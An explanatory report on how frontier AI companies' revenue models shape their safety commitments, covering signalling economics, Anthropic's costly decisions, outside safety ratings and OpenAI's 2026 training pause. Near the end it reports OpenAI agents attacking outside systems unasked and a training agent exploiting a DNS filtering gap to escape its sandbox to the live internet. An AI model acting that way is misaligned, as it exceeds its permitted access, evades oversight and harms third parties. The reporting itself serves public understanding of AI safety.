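# Safety commitments as competitive strategy at frontier AI companies, and the role of revenue models

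## What AI companies sell and what they promise about safety

A safety commitment is a public statement by an artificial intelligence (AI) company that it will take, or refrain from, a stated action to reduce harm from its AI. Most well-known commitments come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. These companies compete for customers, staff, capital and political favour, and a commitment can help or hurt them in each area. For example, a bank may prefer a supplier it considers careful. But keeping a commitment may also mean delaying a model's release or turning away a customer, and how much that hurts the company depends on how it makes money.

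OpenAI created the mass market for chatbots when it released ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded its closest rival, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Google makes Gemini. Meta makes the models behind the assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, has belonged to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX since February 2026. Microsoft sells the Copilot assistant, trains some of its own models and resells other developers' models.

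### How frontier developers earn money

Advertising pays for services that users get free. Google and Meta built their businesses on it, and OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company describing that business as "scaling rapidly". Advertising income rises with the number of users, the time they spend on the service and the value of what they might buy.

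Consumer subscribers, by contrast, pay a fixed monthly fee, while the developer pays for the computing used in every answer. Heavy users are therefore less profitable than light users on the same plan, and the developer gains mainly when people renew or move to a more expensive plan.

Businesses and software developers mostly buy under contracts with usage-based pricing, paying for the amount of model output or computation they use. The common unit is the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic depends heavily on such sales. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found only metered usage and subscriptions among its sources of revenue, with no advertising. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that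 nearly half of the revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Those three companies also compete with Claude.

Some developers can also draw on a larger parent business. Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for AI out of advertising, software and cloud computing. At SpaceX, the satellite internet service Starlink is profitable, but the AI division spends far more than Starlink earns. In the third quarter of 2026, the AI division's capital spending was $16.44 billion (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026), while the connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, had operating income of $2.37 billion (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). A parent can fund an unprofitable model for years if its owners are willing. It also has interests that a company selling only models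 does not, such as protecting an advertising business.

### Revenue and run rates

Published figures for these companies mix two measures, revenue and annualized run rate. Revenue is what a company earned over a past period under accounting rules. If the company is publicly traded, an outside auditor checks the annual total. An annualized run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months. A company that sells $1 billion of services in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it sold almost nothing from January to November.

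A fast-growing company's run rate can be much higher than its revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*, but its 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion. The revenue figure comes from the company's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, which must contain audited annual accounts. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

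Anthropic's revenue run rate had reached about $81 billion by October 31, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that the company annualizes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, using internal data that no outsider has verified. Multiplying its July to September revenue by four gives about $68 billion.

OpenAI is still privately held, so its figures reach the public mostly through leaks. Its run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Forlini's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report that relied on anonymous sources. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage.

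The two companies also count sales through partners differently. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) describes a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. News outlets had put OpenAI's run rate at $70 billion in September because OpenAI had given investors a figure calculated more like Anthropic's. Much of the apparent gap between $50 billion and $81 billion may therefore come from this difference in accounting.

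| Company | Main sources of revenue | Approximate scale | Kind of figure and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, business and usage-based sales, advertising | $50 billion a year | Run rate, end of November 2026, from anonymous sources (Forlini) |
| Anthropic | Usage-based and business sales, subscriptions | $4.6 billion in a year | Audited revenue, 2025 (Rijo) |
| | | $17.0 billion in a quarter | Unaudited revenue, July to September 2026 (Rijo) |
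| | | $81 billion a year | Run rate, October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes) |
| SpaceX, AI division (includes xAI) | Leased computing capacity, Grok, the social network X | $7.6 billion in a quarter | Quarterly revenue, July to September 2026 (Gerut) |
| Google (Alphabet) | Advertising, cloud computing, subscriptions | $400 billion in a year | Audited revenue of the whole group, 2025 |
| Meta | Advertising | $200 billion in a year | Audited revenue of the whole group, 2025 |
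| Microsoft | Business software, cloud computing | $280 billion in a year | Audited revenue of the whole group, year to June 2025 |

The figures for Google, Meta and Microsoft cover everything those groups sell, and AI models are only part of that. They indicate how much money is available to fund the models. The SpaceX figure is also hard to interpret, because it includes rent that Anthropic and Google pay for computing capacity. Anthropic's growth therefore adds to the revenue of the company that makes Grok.

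### Why revenue has to keep growing

Training a model occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months before the model earns anything, and every answer it gives after release uses more computing time. Data centres take years to build, so developers reserve computing capacity long before they know how much they will sell.

Waiting to rent capacity is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on capacity rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. The company named this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, which followed a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and contract discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

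Long contracts avoid the high prices but commit the company to pay. By November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing, and some require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Slightly earlier, Tully (2026) counted seven large contracts worth $630 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of that amount.

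The payment schedule for these contracts shows how much Anthropic expects to grow. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects the total to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for the final three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year, well above the company's run rate in October 2026.

OpenAI faces a similar problem with slower growth. Its run rate in November was about the same as two months earlier and roughly 20 percent below the company's expectations. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026.

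Such obligations make it more expensive to delay a release. If a developer holds back a model for three months of extra tests, it loses three months of sales but still has to pay for computing. Anthropic and OpenAI could each afford a short delay. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and a person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company held $130 billion, nearly three years' worth at the 2026 rate of spending. A long delay, during which customers moved to a rival, would be much harder to bear.

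### Four kinds of safety commitment

The most detailed commitments are safety frameworks, published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

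A safety framework can impose new requirements at an awkward time for a company. In November 2026, weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its policy, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up progress. Rijo reported that crossing this threshold would trigger extra safety rules.

AI companies can revise their own safety frameworks, and they mostly enforce them internally because most such measures are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues noted, however, that a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these measures legal requirements. A 2025 California law, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general seek fines from those that do not, though developers still choose most of the content.

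A product promise is a commitment about what a company will show its users. Anthropic has said that Claude will not carry advertising, and its S-1 gave no sign of a plan to sell any. Management could reverse that decision by announcing a new one, and users could respond by leaving. A consumer protection agency can act against a company that deceives its customers, but openly changing a policy is not usually deception.

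Developers also limit what customers may do with their models, typically through a usage policy that forbids uses such as fraud or weapons development. The developer writes the policy and can amend it, except where a large customer has negotiated fixed terms. The developer is also the main enforcer, and it gives up income each time it closes an account. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers that it later found to be breaking its policies. On revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year, that share would be between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The estimate is evidence that Anthropic looks for violations and finds them, and that these customers paid it in the meantime. It does not include violations that Anthropic missed.

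In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promise to one another or to a government. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below limits it had set itself. No signatory can change the shared text alone, but any of them can stop following it. No court enforces the pledge and it sets no penalties, so a government that wants to do more than publicly criticize a company for breaking it has to pass a law.

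A company's managers and board can change most of these commitments, so it matters whom the board answers to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that the public benefit duty could lead some investors to value the shares less. The duty legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it does not oblige them to keep any particular promise. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over the duty.

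Because there is so little outside enforcement, a commitment lasts mainly as long as the company finds it worth keeping, which depends partly on its rivals. Rivals may copy a safety practice that wins customers or staff, a hoped-for process called a race to the top. In a race to the bottom, companies cut safety effort because a rival that cuts first gains an advantage.

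## How a safety pledge can attract customers, staff and goodwill

A bank comparing two AI models can test how well they write code or summarize contracts, but it can't easily test how carefully each developer checked its model for dangerous behaviour. Even years of trouble-free use might only mean the bank was lucky. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Buyers of such products look for indirect signs of quality, and an AI company's safety pledge can be one.

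### When a pledge is informative

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how such signs work. In his model, employers can't observe how productive applicants are, but they can see who has a degree, and productive people find studying easier. If the extra pay for graduates is worth the effort to productive people but not to others, only productive people get degrees. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of productivity even if the courses taught nothing useful.

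A safety pledge can work the same way. It separates careful companies from careless ones when

cost of keeping the pledge for a careful company ≤ gain from being believed < cost of keeping it for a careless company.

Keeping a safety pledge may cost a careful company less because it already employs safety researchers and its models pass tests sooner. A careless company would have to hire researchers and then delay releases to fix the problems they found.

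The figures below are illustrative. In the first case, the company has to keep its pledge. In the second, it can drop the pledge at any time, and the careless company plans to do so.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Cost if the pledge binds | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Net result if the pledge binds | $1 billion gain | $1 billion loss |
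| Cost if the company can drop the pledge | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Net result if the company can drop the pledge | $1 billion gain | $1.5 billion gain |

Buyers can trust a binding pledge because only the careful company makes it. If companies can drop the pledge at will, the careless company makes it too, and buyers can't use it to tell the two apart. Buyers who realize this will stop paying the full premium. If half of all companies are careful and buyers pay for the average, the gain falls to $1 billion, so the careful company only breaks even while the careless one still makes $0.5 billion.

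Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or withdrawing it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed within hours. They gave up nothing by agreeing, so outsiders had little reason to expect either man's company to slow down as a result.

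A contract can make a promise more expensive to break. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on AI in expert services, argues that a supplier's promise to pay if its work fails can still be an informative signal, because a supplier whose work fails more often should expect to pay more. But such a contract usually compensates the customer, and many of the worst harms from AI would fall on other people. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States could reassure rival states, considers steps that would make a promise difficult or impossible to break later. A company could do something similar by giving an outsider a power that its managers can't take back.

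Spence's condition also assumes that a safety signal costs some companies less because they are more careful, but the reason may be that they have more money. A company with a rich parent can afford a three-month delay more easily than a start-up can, so a delay may be a sign of wealth rather than care.

### Amodei's race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes that these rewards can improve the whole industry. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He says a similar thing happens only "sometimes" with customers and the media.

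In Spence's model, a degree is valuable only while less productive people don't get one. In a race to the top, the first company wants its rivals to copy it, so it loses its advantage if the strategy works. The public still benefits if rivals adopt the practice itself. But if they copy only the wording, buyers again learn nothing from a pledge, because every company has made one.

Amodei also acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, staying in the lead means building more capable models, which speeds up the whole field. It is also hard to show that this influence has worked. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that rivals may have adopted similar safety frameworks because they all faced the same pressure from regulators.

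### What Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei also writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. As evidence, he links to a list of nine decisions he posted in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI.

The clearest example is Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners that defend computer systems. Amodei estimated that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the four-month delay was a large part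 of the lead.

The lost revenue may have been smaller than the lost lead. Ramp, a business payments company that publishes data on AI spending, reported in the spring that Anthropic was already turning away revenue because it lacked computing capacity. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* notes that every Claude plan had usage limits. Anthropic might therefore have struggled to serve many Mythos customers even if it had released the model at once.

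Outsiders have confirmed one direct loss. After Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on military use, OpenAI replaced it on a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which was more dangerous to the company. In its report on Anthropic's clash with the US government, Fortune (2026) counted the label among actions that posed a potentially existential risk to the company.

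Other items on the list are harder to put a dollar figure on. Anthropic refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. It also has strict safeguards against the misuse of biology, which Amodei said rivals sometimes use as a selling point against it. The list also includes support for state AI laws and export controls, detailed public reports on its models, and a contribution of 5 percent of stock to a public benefit fund.

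Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an often critical independent commentary, agrees that the decisions came at substantial cost, and adds that in several cases other considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make them. A forced decision reveals less about how careful a company is, because a careless company in the same position might have made the same one.

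Calvin had also listed nine items, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped promises to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and said the policy change provided necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three other items better, including a letter to Congress that played down incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

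### Why businesses choose a supplier

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company wants "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The best survey evidence that businesses respond is from 2024, when the investment firm Menlo Ventures asked organizations why they had switched models. Willison (2024) quotes the results: 46 percent cited security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent expanded capabilities. The gaps are small, and a company worried about leaks of customer records would give the same "security and safety" answer as one worried that the model might help someone build a weapon.

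Later surveys point more clearly to capability. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 executives at large companies for the investment firm a16z. Those who used Anthropic for software development and data analysis consistently named rapid gains in capability as the reason. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers had its most advanced models at the time, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, in production, and far fewer used its older and cheaper ones. In another part of the survey, 65 percent preferred established software suppliers when they had the choice, citing trust, easier purchasing and integration with their existing systems. That kind of trust favours Microsoft more than a young company with a strong safety policy.

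Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) similarly concluded that "money follows capability". Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to models rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and a16z has invested in OpenAI, so they have reason to favor different suppliers, but both attributed Anthropic's growth to the quality of its models.

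Payment data offer slightly more support for the idea that safety attracts customers. In February 2026, Anthropic won about 70 percent of contests with OpenAI for businesses buying AI for the first time. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, doubted that performance or price could fully explain this, because OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper and roughly as good. He suggested that Claude had become culturally fashionable, partly because of the contrast between the two companies over military work. He was guessing at motives from payment records, and Ramp did not ask the buyers for their reasons.

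The Pentagon's action against Anthropic did not drive businesses away. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share of businesses on Ramp that paid for Anthropic rose by 6.3 percentage points in March, to 30.6 percent. Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway, since the share had also risen by a record 4.9 points in February, almost all of it before the dispute peaked.

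Events later in the year are a better test, because OpenAI had a serious safety failure while its models were improving. That summer, a group of its AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was widely known by late August. Yet in the week of September 7, customers of OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, cautions that OpenRouter's users are mostly developers and individuals, while large companies tend to buy elsewhere. In Ramp's broader count, Anthropic still led in August, with 43.8 percent of businesses to OpenAI's 39.8 percent.

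Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to a period of lower model quality and an impressive new model from OpenAI. Problems with data retention (how long the supplier keeps what customers type) also hurt Anthropic's Fable model. Data retention terms can matter more to finance departments than benchmark scores, according to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026).

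Businesses pay for safety mainly when it protects them, as data security and predictable behaviour do. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect other people. They can also switch suppliers easily. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found that 52 percent of businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI used both, so a supplier with a good reputation can still lose work quickly to a better or cheaper model.

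### Consumers after the Pentagon dispute

Consumers reacted faster and more visibly. In early February 2026, Claude was around number 42 among free iPhone apps in the United States, according to the local broadcaster KQ2. It reached number one on Saturday, February 28, the day after Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract. Sensor Tower (2026) estimated that 295 percent more Americans deleted ChatGPT that Saturday than the day before. Over the four days to March 3, average daily deletions were three times the previous month's level.

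This fits the signalling model fairly well. People who couldn't judge Anthropic's internal testing could see that it had lost a contract. But they were also reacting to OpenAI, which had just taken the work, and some were calling for a boycott. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it is weak evidence that consumers reward precautions against accidents or misuse.

Claude was already rising before the dispute. 9to5Mac, a technology news site, reports that it entered the top ten on February 13, after a Super Bowl campaign that mocked advertising in ChatGPT. News about Claude's effect on the software industry had given it more publicity.

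App rankings measure new downloads over a short period, and many people who download an app soon stop using it. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers at the time, so even a large jump in deletions could leave most of its business intact. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. The number of new users who went on to pay for Claude would be much better evidence of that effect than the app's ranking.

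### Staff

Unlike customers, employees can see whether managers listen to the safety team and whether a deadline has cut a test short. Outsiders should therefore learn more about a company's safety practices from employees' decisions to join or leave than from customers' downloads.

Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough, although personal conflicts played a part. More recently, Huxiu counted 44 people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and 9 who moved the other way. It also reports that Anthropic lost only two people when Meta was making very large offers to AI researchers.

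Those figures are consistent with Amodei's account of hiring, but money could explain them too. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion during the first half of 2026, which gave employees who held shares a strong reason to stay. A better test would compare safety researchers with other staff, or ask candidates who received similar offers why they chose the one they did. Amodei relies on his memory of recruiting, and the candidates he describes had already accepted.

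A reputation for safety also attracts people who will object if the company disappoints them. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation and resigned in September over safety. According to the website The State of AI, he described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Resignations like this make it more damaging for a company to abandon a pledge, because they give the public information it couldn't otherwise get.

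Growth may weaken this pressure. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to preserve its safety culture as it grew. It has also lost goodwill among outside safety specialists. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

### Is safety talk marketing?

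Critics accuse Anthropic of using safety to promote itself. Huxiu summarizes their view as saying that Anthropic talks about principles but cares about business. The State of AI argues that talking about catastrophe had unusually few drawbacks for Anthropic and set its products apart from others. Warnings in a stock market prospectus are different because a company can be legally liable for what it tells investors about risk. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

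Amodei replies with the list of costly decisions, and accepts that a critic could find a selfish motive for each one. For a buyer, the motive matters less than whether a careless company would have done the same. A careless company could easily publish an essay about risk but would find it much harder to hold back its best model for four months. The same test applies to Altman's statement that it would be unwise for OpenAI to list its shares in 2026 because safety work was unfinished. It would be stronger evidence of commitment to safety if OpenAI had been ready to list and had no financial reason to wait.

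Safety warnings also draw accusations of hype, because calling a product dangerous advertises its power. The chief executives of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta have criticized Amodei directly or indirectly, and their complaints include that he exaggerates the risks, according to ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of reporting by The Information. Several of their companies compete with Anthropic or would lose from tighter rules. The article also gives some evidence that Amodei is sincere. He rejected a director's proposal for a cheerful publicity campaign about drug discovery because he considered the stakes existential. Anthropic did later use the risks in its marketing, in a World Cup advertisement that opened with gloomy images, including gravestones.

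A warning can be true and also useful as publicity. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can issue a warning only when it has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival can also infer from it that the laboratory has made progress, and may invest sooner. Ding proves that such warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward for issuing them is preventing a shared accident. The proof doesn't cover a company that also wins customers by warning.

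Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants regulation that would burden its competitors. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Amodei says Anthropic supported the law when doing so was politically dangerous, and argued for a stronger version. Because the law applies to large developers, it does little to keep small competitors out.

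A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in 2026 gave the critics better evidence. Mowshowitz found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but it would have overridden much state law. Calvin objected that it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's systems, including Anthropic's. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

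## Whether outsiders can tell which companies keep their pledges

A safety pledge helps buyers choose a supplier only if they can tell whether the company keeps it. Some of the decisions on Amodei's list were easy to check. Anyone could see, for example, that Anthropic was not selling Mythos to the public in the spring of 2026. But most commitments concern work inside the company, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or protecting its weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Outsiders learn about this work mainly from what the company chooses to publish.

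### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, covering subjects such as testing, security and labelling AI-generated content. The government created no way to monitor whether they kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators that followed the original wording. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met them. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

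The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it lists support the lower figure.) They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. By contrast, all 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps sell the models.

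A zero in this study means that the authors found no adequate published evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. Some companies had good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief.

The scoring could also be too generous. Meta earned the child protection point for working with two child safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. OpenAI's score of 83 percent therefore measures how many items it documented (25 of 30), not how well it did the work.

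### Two outside ratings

Two nonprofits regularly rate AI companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety benchmark results, known incidents, whistleblower protection and positions on legislation. Seven outside experts read the evidence, choose how to weight the indicators, and give grades from A+ to F, which the institute averages. The institute also sends companies a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered in 2026, and it acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

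The institute also campaigns on AI, and this affects what it measures. It gives companies credit for answering the questionnaire and for endorsing a statement it organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that takes precautions but disagrees with the institute about policy could lose marks.

SaferAI's rating is narrower because it considers only the text of companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports SaferAI's scores for 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "may consider", but a company could score well with detailed promises that it later breaks, and a careful company that writes little would score badly. The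 median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion would have scored 51 percent.

| Company | White House study (evidence to end of 2024) | SaferAI (frameworks of 2025) | Future of Life Institute (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66 out of 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.01) |
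| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |

The SaferAI scores cited here are from before it updated its ratings in July 2026, so they describe older frameworks. They predate the version of Anthropic's policy that dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally.

Five companies appear in both ratings, and the order differs only for Google and Meta, which SaferAI placed one percentage point apart. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when grading safety frameworks, although its own experts did the scoring. Both organizations also rely heavily on the same company documents. The gaps between companies, and sometimes their order, also vary considerably between ratings. SaferAI puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI,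 the White House study puts OpenAI ahead, and a third rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. A buyer can reasonably conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI document their safety work better than xAI does, but not that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI.

Companies with good written policies can also act questionably. The institute found Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable on paper, but criticized the company for enforcing an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking. Anthropic ranked first overall, but when journalists asked Amodei whether its models had played a part in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded he did not know how the military had used them. He maintained that the use did not break Anthropic's rules, because a human had made the final decision. If a company can't see how a customer uses its model, outsiders are unlikely to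 be able to check whether that use stays within the company's limits.

### Whether bad grades change behaviour

The Future of Life Institute publishes safety grades for AI companies partly to embarrass them into doing better. Meta's score rose from 1.06 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) to 1.32 a year later, and the reviewers credited the company with a more detailed safety framework. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, rose from 0.62 to 0.88, while Anthropic's score hardly moved. The institute changed its indicators between the two editions, so small differences may mean nothing.

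Even where a company clearly improved, the grade may not have caused the improvement. The Future of Life Institute itself observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Meta would have had to write more to meet those deadlines even if no one had graded it.

xAI reacted differently. Its score fell from 1.23 to 0.65 over the year, and in 2026 it failed to answer the questionnaire. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings mainly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A company whose customers and recruits did not choose it for its safety record has little to lose from an F.

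### OpenAI's pause in training

Stopping work costs a developer much more than publishing a document. OpenAI halted training in September 2026, after one of its own safeguards failed.

On September 20, OpenAI was training an AI agent to search for information in what was supposed to be only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of computers, and used it to reach the live internet and a public chatbot. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the agent could not get online and that monitoring would catch it if it did.

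OpenAI first stopped the affected training run. It later stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools such as a web browser. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further attempts to break the system.

OpenAI says the pause ran from September 20 to October 1, but the wider halt was probably shorter. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after another disclosure on Friday, September 25, so the wider halt would have lasted about six days. Customers seem to have lost nothing, since KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* described what later restarted as training and internal use.

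Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that the training had stopped, that the halt covered everything the company listed, or that the repair worked. An assessor with an employee's access could have checked these points. OpenAI decided when it had met its own conditions, and it announced the restart on October 23, three weeks after the date it gives for the end of the pause. Press reports also differed on when OpenAI had paused before. Condon dated the previous halt to July, after the attack on Hugging Face, while eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

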